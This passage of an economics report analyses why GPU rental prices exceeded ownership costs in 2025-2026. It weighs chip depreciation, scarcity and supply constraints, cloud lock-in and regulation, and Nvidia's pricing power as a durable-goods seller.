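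Fraud is a strong word for depreciation schedules that companies publish in their annual reports, where readers who prefer three years can recalculate the figures. American accounting rules also leave room for judgement because, according to National Law Review, they allow any systematic and rational method, and equal yearly write-downs are only a convention. The more useful question is whether six years is too long.

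Burry's critics include the research firm Alpine Macro, which pointed out in a note reported by Fortune that software written for new chips often speeds up old ones too, including Nvidia's A100, then five years old. SiliconANGLE, another critic, compares GPUs with ordinary servers. Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in 2020 because it kept finding customers for the old ones, and the other large clouds followed.

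The same should happen to GPUs if each chip can move from training the best models to answering users' questions and then to general scientific computing. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, tests that idea and concludes that there are probably too few buyers for old chips. Nvidia was then selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and the market for old chips was a fraction of that size.

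Few sale prices exist to show which depreciation schedule is right. Wing found that the broadest public record of used GPU sales covers 10,911 units over three years, worth $26.3 million. It estimates that a cluster two or three years old would sell for 50 to 70% of the new price if the buyer keeps it running in place, and for 30 to 50% if a distressed seller has to take it apart. At that age, a six-year schedule would leave between half and two-thirds of the price, a four-year schedule between a quarter and a half, and a three-year schedule a third at most. National Law Review's figure for the H100, under half the new price by year three, also falls between the four-year and six-year schedules.

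Nvidia takes the most optimistic position. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Times, reports the company's claim that its most specialised chips can earn revenue for ten years. Nvidia has been much more cautious with its own money. It has said that some deals in its $500 billion lending plan could guarantee no more than 25% of the residual value. Wing read the terms of a separate guarantee of up to $105 billion on data centres for OpenAI and found that it covers the buildings and power equipment but not the chips.

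An H100 bought in mid-2023 was more than three years old by late November 2026, and still rented for several times the roughly 67 cents an hour it costs to keep running. It has already outlasted the economic life of two to three years that, according to Wing, Burry and the short seller Jim Chanos expect of a chip. Their estimate could still prove right for chips bought at 2026 prices, because Nvidia releases a new generation every year and the shortage won't last forever.

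Burry's argument that chips lose their value in three years, if correct, supports the view that rents are competitive. Chips would then cost much more to own than the standard estimates suggest, and the premium of rents over that cost would be smaller. On that assumption, the typical one-year H100 contract of October 2025, at $1.70 an hour, would have paid a third less than the chip cost to own. People who defend six-year depreciation schedules assume a lower cost, so they have a larger premium to explain.

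### The value of waiting

In their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave another reason for rents to exceed cost. A firm that can't undo a purchase should buy only if it expects to do better than break even, because buying now means giving up the chance to wait and see. Purchases of GPU servers fit this description fairly well, since the servers are hard to resell and some loan agreements bar the owner from selling them.

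An H100, with its share of the server and network, costs about $42,000 and breaks even at $1.91 an hour if customers rent it all year. Suppose the rent is $2.20 today, and that in a year it will be either 60 cents higher or 60 cents lower, with equal odds, and then stay there. In today's money, buying now brings an expected profit of about $9,800. Waiting a year and buying only if the rent has risen brings about $13,700, because the firm avoids owning a chip that rents for $1.60. Waiting is better until today's rent reaches about $2.42, roughly a quarter above the break-even rent.

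A firm that waits, however, may find that rivals have bought chips and pushed rents down. Dixit and Pindyck show that the gap between rent and cost persists even under competition. New purchases keep rents from climbing far above the level that attracts them, but rents can fall well below cost because firms can't reverse their purchases. Rents in good years therefore have to make up for losses in bad ones. If an H100 rents at $1.60 for two of its five years, it has to average about $2.12 in the other three to break even, before interest.

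How much of the 2026 premium this could explain depends on how much firms expected rents to move. In the example, it would make sense to wait until rents were double the ownership cost only if a firm expected rents to move by about 60% in either direction within a year. B200 rents moved by much more than that in 2026.

But server prices were rising that year, and SemiAnalysis described neoclouds hurrying to buy before they rose again. A firm that expects to pay more next year has little reason to wait. The theory fits 2025 better, when most observers expected H100 rents to keep falling steeply, so owners had good reason to hold back. That caution probably contributed to the shortage that followed.

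### Why rents jump before supply does

In any given month the number of working AI chips is nearly fixed. If more people want them, the rent has to rise until enough customers drop out, and it rises more when customers are less willing to do without the chips.

Suppose that demand at the going rent increases by 30% and no new chips arrive. If a 10% higher rent reduces use by about 10%, the rent rises by 30%. If it reduces use by only 5%, the rent rises by about 70%, and if it reduces use by 2.5%, the rent nearly triples. SemiAnalysis thought demand in early 2026 was close to the least responsive of these cases, because customers were getting 5 to 10 times what they paid for AI tools and could absorb much higher rents. These increases don't require a monopolist, since a thousand small owners who each charged what the market would bear would arrive at the same rent.

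Nebius's prices show that costs can't account for such jumps. Scott (2026), in *Foreign Policy Journal*, reports that Nebius charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.10 for a B300 in May, and that it had raised both rates by more than half by October. The chips Nebius already had did not cost 50% more to own in October than in May.

Old chips earn scarcity rent too. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) compares chips by how much data they can read from memory in an hour, which determines how fast most models generate text. By Matsuoka's figures, a GB300 bought in 2026 costs about $2.76 an hour and reads about 2.6 times as much as an H100. If anyone could rent a GB300 at that cost, nobody would pay more than $1.05 an hour for an H100 to do this work. Matsuoka leaves out interest, and adding it raises the limit to about $1.27.

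One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026. Some customers may have preferred the older chip, since SemiAnalysis says H100s can be the best value for training. Many others probably rented H100s because they couldn't get anything newer.

### What held supply back in 2026

Nishball and colleagues say that the main obstacle was data-centre space in 2025, chip production by early 2026, and increasingly money by the middle of that year.

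Memory was the worst hardware problem. Accelerators need a lot of fast memory, which Matsuoka says makes up 40 to 50% of their component cost. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, as the three big manufacturers moved most of their production to accelerator and server memory. New factories will not add much supply before 2027 or 2028, and the leadership of SK hynix, one of the three, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030. SemiAnalysis also reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's designs, had little spare capacity for the most advanced processor chips.

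Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis. Some operators decided that returns at the new prices were too low and delayed or cancelled their clusters. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

Electricity was still a limit, though less of one than in 2025. Prices for data-centre space and gas turbines rose along with everything else. Matsuoka treats nearly every site as short of power, and a site with no power to spare can add new chips only by switching off old ones. A delivery of 10,000 new chips to such a site therefore adds less than 10,000 chips' worth of computing.

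Credit is the hardest of these to judge. In December 2025, *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) described a rush to lend. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues found that lenders would readily finance chips if the borrower had a five-year contract with a hyperscaler or an equally safe customer, and hardly at all otherwise. A new neocloud needed a customer to get a loan, money to win a customer, and both to get data-centre space. It could borrow without such a contract, but at about 10% instead of 5.62%, which cut its pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4% in their model.

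Credit conditions tightened further that autumn. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported growing scepticism among investors. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes Nebius taking a 364-day loan from Citi in October, while the market for riskier company bonds was on hold until after the midterm elections.

The finance blog ZeroHedge carried a claim that lenders had cut what they would lend against chips from 80% of the chips' value to 50%. Other reporting gives this little support. Nishball and colleagues put the usual loan at 70 to 80% of value in July 2026, and Wing puts the first big one, to CoreWeave in 2023, at about 70%. In October, the lenders in the Reuters story were asking Nvidia for stronger guarantees. That month Lambda borrowed $1.0 billion at a fixed 6.78% against contracts with two highly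 rated customers, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026).

A figure of 50% would make sense for a lender that relied on the chips alone, since Wing estimates that a distressed sale would recover 30 to 50% of the new price. Some loans may be like that, but the claim is unconfirmed and probably wrong for the market as a whole.

If credit were tight, it would raise rents mainly by reducing the number of chips built into clusters, and much less by raising the cost of each chip. A neocloud with $100 million of its own can buy $500 million of servers if lenders advance 80% of the price, but only $200 million if they advance 50%. That drop in lending adds about 12 cents an hour to the break-even rent of an H100.

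### Whether owners or big customers made the shortage

Scarcity can be deliberate. Owners might keep chips off the market to raise rents, or large customers might tie up so many that everyone else has to compete for the rest.

Keeping chips idle is profitable only for a very large owner. Suppose one owner switches off 1% of all the chips on the market. It loses the rent on those chips, minus about 21 cents an hour per chip in saved electricity, but earns higher rents on the rest of its fleet. If a 10% rise in rent reduces use by 5%, then removing 1% of supply raises rents by about 2%. At a rent of $3 an hour, the owner profits only if it holds about 47% of the market. If customers are half as responsive to price, it needs about 23%.

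The three hyperscalers hold 65% of the general cloud market, so the largest has at least 22%, though its share of rented AI chips may differ. One hyperscaler acting alone might therefore just gain from withholding capacity if customers barely reacted to price, but a neocloud almost certainly could not.

In the spring of 2026, on-demand capacity was also sold out everywhere SemiAnalysis looked, so there was no sign of idle chips. Delay is harder to rule out. SemiAnalysis wrote that neoclouds could now open clusters on their own schedule and use the rising prices to pick the best customers. This means some chips reached the market later than they might have. But a small seller with no power over the price would also wait if it expected higher rents next month, just as a farmer might store grain.

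The objection about long contracts is stronger. AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, often for 24,000 chips or more. SemiAnalysis reported that these developers were also renewing their contracts for old H100 and H200 clusters, so those chips did not become available to customers who wanted shorter terms. By July, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted the whole contract paid in advance. Companies that run models for other people mostly refuse to commit for more than a year, so they did not get chips.

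A chip that a large developer has reserved under a long contract still does useful work, and without the contract the developer would be bidding for chips elsewhere. Long contracts therefore need not make chips scarcer overall, but they make short-term rents much more volatile. For example, a market might have 100 chips and new demand for 5 more, with customers who cut their use by about 5% when rents rise by 10%. If every customer has to compete for chips, rents rise by about 10%. If 80 of the chips are under long contracts and their users don't cut back, only the users of the other 20 can make room for the new demand, and short-term rents rise by 56%. Some of the autumn premium in the spot indexes probably came from this effect, so those indexes overstate how scarce chips were across the market.

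Contracts do cause a real shortage when the contracted chips sit idle. In early December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that startups had ordered too many servers and were quietly looking for someone to take the surplus. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that one of these startups was a healthy business earning tens of millions of dollars a month, and that such firms pay for their servers even when no training run is using them. Some of those servers were probably idle while other companies waited for chips.

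High rents tend to discourage customers from leaving chips idle, because they could earn $9 an hour by subletting each one. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters as early as the spring. Lenders are also partly responsible for the long contracts, since they would rarely finance a cluster without one. Rents can't show whether some developers signed partly to keep chips away from rivals.

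### What competition predicts

If competition explains the rents, premiums should disappear when supply catches up. That happened to the H100 between 2023 and October 2025.

In mid-2026 the market seemed to expect rents to fall again. Nishball and colleagues put the GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a fixed six-year contract. Ignoring interest, the two prices are consistent if one-year rents fall by about 22% a year, to about $2 in the sixth year. On that reading, much of the $6.75 compensates the chip's owner for later years, when the chip will earn much less.

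By early December, prices had started to fall in one part of the market. Faisal relays reports that some long leases had dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks and that server makers were cutting prices, while the published rent indexes, which mostly cover neoclouds, held fairly steady. This is roughly the pattern to expect if customers thought more chips were coming but didn't have them yet, because the price of a long lease depends on future rents and the spot price doesn't. Long leases could also have fallen because a few overcommitted startups were desperate to sell, in which case the drop may not last.

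The other prediction is that chips earn an ordinary return on average over their whole lives, with high returns for owners who bought at a good time offsetting low returns for those who didn't. The H100 fits this loosely, since its early buyers did well and its late ones earned very little.

The GB300 is harder to reconcile with this view. With Nvidia's guarantee, the neocloud in Nishball and colleagues' example earns 25.4% a year if things go well and about nothing if it has to use the guarantee. For the expected return to be 15%, investors would have to put the chance of needing the guarantee at about 40%, but Nishball and colleagues say that neither side intends to use it. Either investors are more worried than they sound, or the expected return is higher than ordinary.

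Some buyers can earn high returns in a competitive market if others lose money, and Matsuoka expects that some will. Matsuoka projects that chips bought in 2026 will do worst if prices for the best AI models hold up, that chips bought in 2028 and 2029 will do worst if those prices fall, and that only chips bought in 2027 will be safe in both cases.

Rents would count heavily against the competitive explanation if they stayed at double the cost of ownership after the new memory factories opened, while owners had chips they couldn't rent out. So would high profits, year after year, for owners who bought at bad times as well as good ones.

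## The view that customers are locked in to the large clouds

A premium caused by lock-in could last much longer than one caused by a shortage, which should vanish when enough new chips arrive. Lock-in depends on switching costs, meaning whatever customers must spend or lose to move to another provider. A cloud can charge its existing customers more than its rivals would, up to the point where moving becomes worthwhile.

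### How lock-in raises prices

The economist Paul Klemperer worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. In *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), he showed that competing firms may charge their existing customers as much as a cartel would, without any agreement between them, and that the prospect of those profits makes firms compete harder for customers early on.

Suppose, for example, that a customer needs H100s for two years and that several clouds can each supply them at an ownership cost of $2.64 an hour. Switching clouds after the first year would cost the customer 50 cents for every GPU-hour it needs in the second. No rival can charge less than $2.64 without losing money, so moving to one would cost the customer at least $3.14 an hour in total, and its current cloud can charge just under that. The clouds expect this profit of about 50 cents an hour in the second year, so they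 compete for the customer by cutting the first-year price to about $2.14.

In symbols, with *c* for the ownership cost, *s* for the switching cost per GPU-hour and *r* for the yearly interest rate, the first-year and second-year prices are:

$$p_1 = c - \frac{s}{1+r} \qquad\qquad p_2 = c + s$$

In present value, the early discount exactly cancels the later premium, so the cloud earns an ordinary return. Someone who saw only the second-year bill, with rent 19% above cost, might suspect a monopoly, even though the first-year rent was below cost. A high price for an established customer therefore doesn't prove a high lifetime profit.

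The cloud also can't collect the full switching cost every year. In a longer relationship, a rival that won the customer in the second year would have the same hold over it from the third, so the rival would offer a discount to win it. Working backwards from the final year shows that the current cloud can extract a total of one switching cost in present value, however many years remain. If a move costs $200,000 and interest is 9.33%, the premium is only about $17,000 a year until the last year.

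Clouds may not give back all the profit from lock-in when they compete for new customers, however. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer surveyed two decades of this research in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) and concluded that lock-in more often softens competition than sharpens it. One reason is that many firms charge old and new customers the same price. A cloud with many captive customers then loses a lot of money by cutting its price, so it keeps the price high and lets smaller rivals win the newcomers. Newcomers may also fail to foresee what they will pay later. Clouds can give away only so much computing at the start, because free computing attracts people who only want to mine cryptocurrency.

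### How large a switching cost would have to be

Suppose a company that rents 100 chips would have to spend $200,000 to move. It uses 876,000 GPU-hours a year, so the move would cost about 23 cents per GPU-hour on a one-year contract, and that is the most its cloud could add to the price over that year. Amazon's prepaid H100 price in summer 2026 was $5.19 an hour, $2.55 above ownership cost. Sustaining that gap would require a switching cost of about $2.2 million for this company. On 10,000 chips, a premium of $3 an hour would total about $263 million over a year.

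During a shortage, Amazon's price should be compared with competitors' prices rather than with the cost of ownership, because a customer who left Amazon couldn't have rented an H100 at cost from anyone else. Nebius listed it at $4.50 an hour from October, 69 cents below Amazon's price. For a customer renting 100 chips for a year, a switching cost of about $600,000 would cancel the savings from moving. Prepaid blocks can be much shorter, and for a two-week block $23,000 would be enough, which is about six weeks' pay for an engineer earning $200,000 a year.

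Lock-in can therefore let a cloud charge a substantial hourly premium on a small or short job. It can do so on a large cluster only if the switching cost grows with the number of chips, as it does for some of the ties between customers and a cloud. The table gives estimates of how much each tie could add to the hourly rent over a one-year contract.

| Tie | 100 chips | 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
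| A move that costs a flat $200,000 | 23 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Fees for moving 2 terabytes of data per chip | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Fees for moving 25 terabytes of data per chip | 14 cents | 14 cents |
| One month of paid tuning at $4 per GPU-hour | 33 cents | 33 cents |
| A spending commitment that the customer can't meet without renting the chips | up to the whole rent | up to the whole rent |

### Transfer fees and engineering time

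Clouds charge egress fees, usually by the gigabyte, when customers move data out. These fees have drawn a lot of attention from regulators. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, argued that the fees hardly matter for AI. They wrote that keeping data near the chips isn't important, except for the very biggest users, because "egress costs are tiny".

Transfer fees are small compared with rent. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, a later SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) assume between 2 and 25 terabytes of storage per chip, based on customer surveys. The table prices transfers at 5 cents a gigabyte, which is about Amazon's advertised rate for very large volumes. At that rate, moving 25 terabytes costs $1,250 per chip, while a year's rent is more than $20,000.

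Transfer fees matter more if the data has to move repeatedly. A company might keep its main store of data at Amazon, rent chips elsewhere, and send fresh copies across every month. At 25 terabytes per chip per month, the fees would be about $1.70 per GPU-hour, enough to cancel out most discounts a neocloud could offer. Few training jobs need repeated transfers, because engineers can copy the training data once. They are more likely for a business whose models constantly read from company databases.

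Engineering time is a larger cost than one-off transfers, mostly because the chips are unproductive while engineers work. Customers told SemiAnalysis that it can take several engineers weeks or months to get Amazon's cluster network to perform as well as the standard alternatives, often with the whole cluster set aside. Renting 5,184 chips at $4 per chip-hour costs about $15 million a month. Two engineers who spend a week each month on network problems add only about $92,000 a year.

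The hourly cost of tuning depends heavily on the length of the contract. A month of tuning adds 11 cents an hour to a three-year contract and $1.33 to a three-month one. On 10,000 chips, that month costs about $29 million, so tuning would have to last nine months to reach the $263 million needed for a $3 premium.

These setup costs mostly fall on customers moving *to* a hyperscaler. Nanos and colleagues found that networks at the best neoclouds worked well with little or no setup, and that trials there were generally free. The tuning a customer has already done at Amazon is a sunk cost, so it is no reason to stay. For training clusters, setup costs probably protect the neoclouds from the hyperscalers more than the other way round.

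The size of this advantage is less certain. Nanos and colleagues call the engineering effort at hyperscalers a critical assumption of their model. With equal GPU prices, this effort helps make a hyperscaler cluster cost 10% more over three years than one at a top neocloud. According to Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster*, Nebius commissioned SemiAnalysis to model the same three workloads and was cheapest in all three. Nebius is also one of the three companies behind the article's composite "gold-tier" neocloud. The customer reports may still be accurate, but Amazon would probably dispute that a month of paid tuning is typical.

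### Commitments, credits and bundles

Committed-spend agreements can bind customers much more tightly. A customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one cloud over several years in exchange for a discount on everything it buys there, and pays the difference if it falls short.

Suppose a company has committed to spending $10 million a year with Amazon. It spends $7 million on databases, storage and ordinary servers, and $3 million on GPUs. A neocloud offers the same GPUs for $2 million. If the company accepts, it still owes Amazon $10 million, so its total bill rises to $12 million. Even if the neocloud gave the GPUs away, the company would save nothing by switching. AI developers' contracts for tens of thousands of chips bind them in the same way, and are among the few forms of lock-in that could reach $263 million.

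But the tie disappears if the company would spend more than the minimum even without the GPUs. If the rest of its bill were $12 million, moving the GPUs to the neocloud would save the full $1 million. Companies whose AI use is growing quickly will often be in this position, because they signed their commitments when their bills were smaller.

A commitment also doesn't let the cloud charge whatever it likes, because the customer agrees to the terms at the outset, when rivals can still bid. In the two-year model, this is the stage at which clouds give away their future profits. The protection is weaker if the discount is a percentage off the list price, as is common, because the cloud can raise the list price during the contract. Amazon's two price increases for prepaid GPUs in 2026 would have applied to any customer with such terms.

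Start-up credits work much like the model's first-year discount. A young company gets free computing, builds its product around the cloud's services, and starts paying when the credits run out. If switching clouds costs $200,000 and clouds compete fully for new customers, credits should be worth up to about $200,000 less a year's interest. A cloud that offers much less than it expects to collect in later premiums would be keeping some of those premiums as profit.

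Software and chips that only one cloud offers also tie customers to that cloud. Code written for Google's TPUs needs rework before it runs on Nvidia GPUs, whereas an H100 is the same chip at Amazon and CoreWeave. Amazon does offer a tool, usable only on its cloud, that lets a training job recover from a hardware failure in under two minutes instead of about fifteen. Nanos and colleagues confirmed the speed on a small cluster. In their tests of alternatives that customers could use elsewhere, a free tool slowed similar jobs by more than 10%, and a commercial one ran at full speed but needed a few idle servers in reserve. Amazon's tool also takes up memory on the chips, and the model assumes a 5% loss of performance.

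Amazon's practice suggests that such software wasn't essential, at least in 2023. Patel and Nishball reported that Amazon trained Titan, its best model at the time, with Nvidia's software instead of SageMaker, the platform it sells to customers for training models.

Security approval is harder to price. A bank, hospital or government department may restrict its data to providers that its security staff or a regulator has approved. American federal agencies, for example, generally need cloud services to pass a government programme called FedRAMP. A neocloud can't win such a customer at any price until it has the right approval, and the customer's own review may take months. The need for approval should matter very little to an AI start-up training on public data, but a great deal to a hospital that wants to run a model on patient records.

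Licensing terms can also favour one cloud, chiefly Microsoft's Azure. Running Windows Server or the SQL Server database can cost more on a rival's cloud. This matters a lot to ordinary businesses but barely affects training clusters, which almost always run Linux.

### What hyperscaler customers pay

If the large clouds lock customers in, established customers with few alternatives should pay more than customers who can shop around. SemiAnalysis's price data fit this prediction. Large customers of the best neoclouds pay close to the 25th percentile of the rental prices in these data, while customers with volume discounts from hyperscalers pay between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Large enterprises that buy GPUs under a general agreement with a hyperscaler can expect to pay more than the 75th percentile, partly because of extra charges.

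In December 2025, the middle half of prices for one-year H100 contracts spanned 55 cents per chip-hour. On 100 chips, that gap comes to about $480,000 a year, and the ordinary costs of moving and a spending commitment could easily explain it. On 10,000 chips, it comes to $48 million a year, more than the cost of a month of tuning.

Hyperscaler list prices overstate the premium. For a cluster of 2,048 B200s in August 2025, Nanos and colleagues used a hyperscaler price of $3.10 per hour, 75% below the on-demand list price, and a neocloud price of $2.40. Both are below the estimated ownership cost of $3.22 for a B200 rented all year, so even the large clouds may have been earning no premium over cost on these chips at the bottom of the market.

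The hyperscaler was 29% more expensive than the top neocloud on the GPU-hour rate alone, but 61% more expensive after adding storage, support, cluster management software and setup. Support at Amazon, for example, adds between 3% and 10% to the whole cloud bill. If a hyperscaler does profit from lock-in, some of that profit probably comes from these extras, which the rental premium per GPU-hour doesn't include.

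The most revealing example is SemiAnalysis's 512-chip cluster that answers users' questions, which costs 59% more at a hyperscaler. Using the cheaper provider takes only two weeks of setup work for one engineer, or less than a fifth of a cent per GPU-hour over a year. A customer who pays the higher price must therefore have another reason to stay. It could be a spending commitment, a security rule, data already stored there or greater trust in a large provider. But the example is a model built from typical prices, so it doesn't show that any particular customer turned down a cheaper offer.

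Lock-in also explains the level of hyperscaler prices better than it explains their movements. Switching costs didn't rise sharply between October 2025 and October 2026, but rents did. Under the theory, clouds should have offered newcomers bargains in early 2026 in the hope of charging them more later, but on-demand capacity was sold out, and some customers were bidding $14 an hour for Amazon's interruptible B200s, which come with almost no commitment. McDougall and colleagues describe developers who experiment or have sudden bursts of users as price-sensitive and weakly attached to their providers, so a steep price for such customers points to scarcity.

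### The British investigation

Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, investigated between 2023 and 2025 whether customers could leave the large clouds. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, and Google had 5 to 10%. Less than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

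A low rate of switching doesn't by itself prove lock-in. In the two-year model, nobody switches because each cloud keeps its price just low enough that moving isn't worthwhile, but satisfied customers wouldn't switch either. The CMA also had evidence from customers, many of whom said that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits.

Its findings on particular ties were more mixed:

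| Tie | The CMA's finding in July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Transfer fees | Harm competition, especially for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data |
| Technical differences between clouds | Harm competition |
| Microsoft's software licensing | Harms competition by weakening Amazon and Google |
| Committed-spend agreements | Common, but don't harm competition in their current form |
| Start-up and other credits | No harm at present, though harm could develop if they grew |

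The CMA cleared committed-spend agreements because rivals can profitably compete against them. In the model, this is the competition for the customer before the contract begins. The agreements could still affect GPU rentals halfway through a contract, when a neocloud may be unable to match them at any price.

The most striking finding was that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google more at wholesale to license some software than it charged some of its own cloud customers at retail.

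The CMA also found that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. This is evidence against the idea that competition forces cloud companies to return all lock-in profits to customers. UK spending on cloud services had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, and if much of that growth came from new customers, their discounts should have held down the companies' overall returns. However, the finding covers all cloud services, and returns on GPUs alone could be very different.

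The CMA concluded that GPU rental was not significantly affecting competition among the general clouds, because customers can't use GPUs in place of ordinary servers and those renting GPUs were a small group, mainly AI developers. AI services played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though the CMA expected that to change. Its case for lock-in is therefore mainly about businesses that run databases and applications in the cloud, and it applies to GPU prices only to the extent that those businesses also rent GPUs from their usual provider.

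The investigation recommended that the CMA's board prioritise inquiries into giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. The board chose a softer approach in March 2026. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies volunteered to let departing UK customers move their data out free of charge for at least 180 days, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. They also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers who use several clouds transfer data between them, and to connect their data centres directly to those of rivals.

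Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents the outcome as a sign of a healthy market, citing heavy investment by neoclouds and the faster growth of Google's cloud than Amazon's or Microsoft's in late 2025. The neoclouds are good evidence that GPU customers have alternatives. They are much weaker evidence that a company that has spent ten years building on Azure's databases has them, because most neoclouds don't offer an equivalent.

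The CMA checked progress in October. AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and built direct links to other clouds, starting with Google, according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between them. It will report again in spring 2027, and a full investigation remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). In November the CMA asked developers how easily they could switch, with answers due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

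Microsoft's licensing terms are now part of a separate case. The board saw no material progress on them, so the CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026 and proposed strategic market status in October. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final ruling.

### The European rules

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits switching charges to the cost of the move and bans them from 12 January 2027. A cloud may not require more than two months' notice from a departing customer. It may still charge at cost for ongoing transfers between two clouds that a customer uses side by side.

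The ban will probably have little effect on GPU rents. Transfer fees could add at most a few cents an hour to a typical cluster's cost, and Amazon and Microsoft already had programmes that waived them for customers who were leaving. The law's definition of switching charges also excludes penalties for ending a contract early, so the ban leaves mostly in place the long-term commitments that do the most to keep AI customers from switching.

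Hogg and Bulla (2026), of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, make a similar argument about the whole cloud market in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*. They regard the end of transfer fees as harmless but unproductive, and think lawmakers should target the way the hyperscalers bundle their products. Their argument fits the price evidence for GPUs, where storage, support and software account for much of the hyperscalers' extra cost.

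The EU's other tool is the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The law covers cloud computing, but no cloud service had qualified automatically. One of the tests is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that individual cloud users are hard to count because clouds sell mainly through contracts with businesses. The European Commission can also designate a company after a market investigation, and in November 2025 it opened one into Amazon's cloud and another into Microsoft's.

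The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 8 December 2026. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the companies' leading position over nearly two decades and proprietary technical features that make it hard for businesses to leave. It adds that heavy investment in AI services is reinforcing these features. The CMA had found in July 2025 that AI played only a limited role in customers' choices, so the two regulators differ somewhat on this point, though their decisions were almost a year and a half apart.

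Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. They will have to let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and they may not restrict customers from switching between software services on their clouds. Kirkwood notes that lawmakers wrote few of the act's other duties with cloud computing in mind. In a third investigation, the Commission is still examining whether the act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market.

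*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google. Google has 14% of the world cloud market, compared with 21% for Microsoft and 28% for Amazon. Its TPUs are also harder to switch away from than Nvidia's GPUs.

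## The view that the chip maker holds the power

Cloud companies can only rent out chips they have managed to buy, and most of them buy from Nvidia. If Nvidia has market power, it may be the source of high rents, rather than the cloud companies.

The rental premium doesn't directly measure Nvidia's power, because ownership cost already includes whatever Nvidia charges for a server. If Nvidia raised its prices until its customers earned only an ordinary return, the premium would disappear just when Nvidia was taking the most. A large premium means the chips' owners are collecting money that Nvidia might have collected, either because Nvidia can't charge more or because it gains something by charging less.

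### The durable-goods problem

Accelerators last several years, so chips already sold compete with new ones. In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase explained why this could leave even a monopolist with little power over price. He imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some plots at a high price, the owner would do better to sell more at a lower price than to keep the rest, and each round of sales would lead to a cheaper one.

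Buyers who expected a price cut would refuse the high price and wait. Coase conjectured that if the owner could cut prices quickly enough, even the first plots of land would sell for close to cost. *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) describes such a monopolist as competing with her own future self.

*Durable-Goods Monopolists* (Bulow, 1982) reduces the problem to two periods. Suppose one company makes a machine that lasts two years. The machine costs nothing to make, the interest rate is zero, and the yearly rent on each machine is 10 minus the number of machines in use.

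If the company rents out its machines, it earns the most by renting out 5 of them at 5 a year each. It then earns 25 a year, or 50 in total.

If it sells them instead, it would like to sell 5 in the first year for 10 each, which is two years' rent, and then stop. That would also bring in 50. But in the second year it could sell another 2.5 machines at 2.5 each and earn 6.25 more. This would cut the value of the first buyers' machines that year from 5 to 2.5. Because those buyers expect this, they pay only 7.5 each at the start, and the company ends up with 43.75 in total.

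It can do slightly better by selling fewer machines at first. If it sells *q*₁ in the first year, its best second-year quantity is half of what the market could still absorb. The first buyers pay one year's rent plus the second-year price:

$$q_2 = p_2 = \frac{10-q_1}{2} \qquad\qquad p_1 = (10-q_1) + p_2$$

Total income is highest when *q*₁ is 4. The company sells 4 machines at 9 each and then 3 more at 3 each, for a total of 36 + 9 = 45. Selling earns a tenth less than renting. A company that rents still owns its old machines, so it would bear the loss if rents fell and has no reason to let them fall.

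### Why Nvidia escapes most of it

Nvidia's prices are nowhere near cost. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. A few changes to Bulow's example bring it closer to the chip market, and each of them makes selling less costly:

| Case | Renting earns | Selling earns | Loss from selling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic example | 50 | 45 | 10% |
| Demand grows, so that second-year rent is 20 minus the number in use | 125 | 120 | 4% |
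| Half the machines wear out after one year | 50 | 48.5 | 3% |
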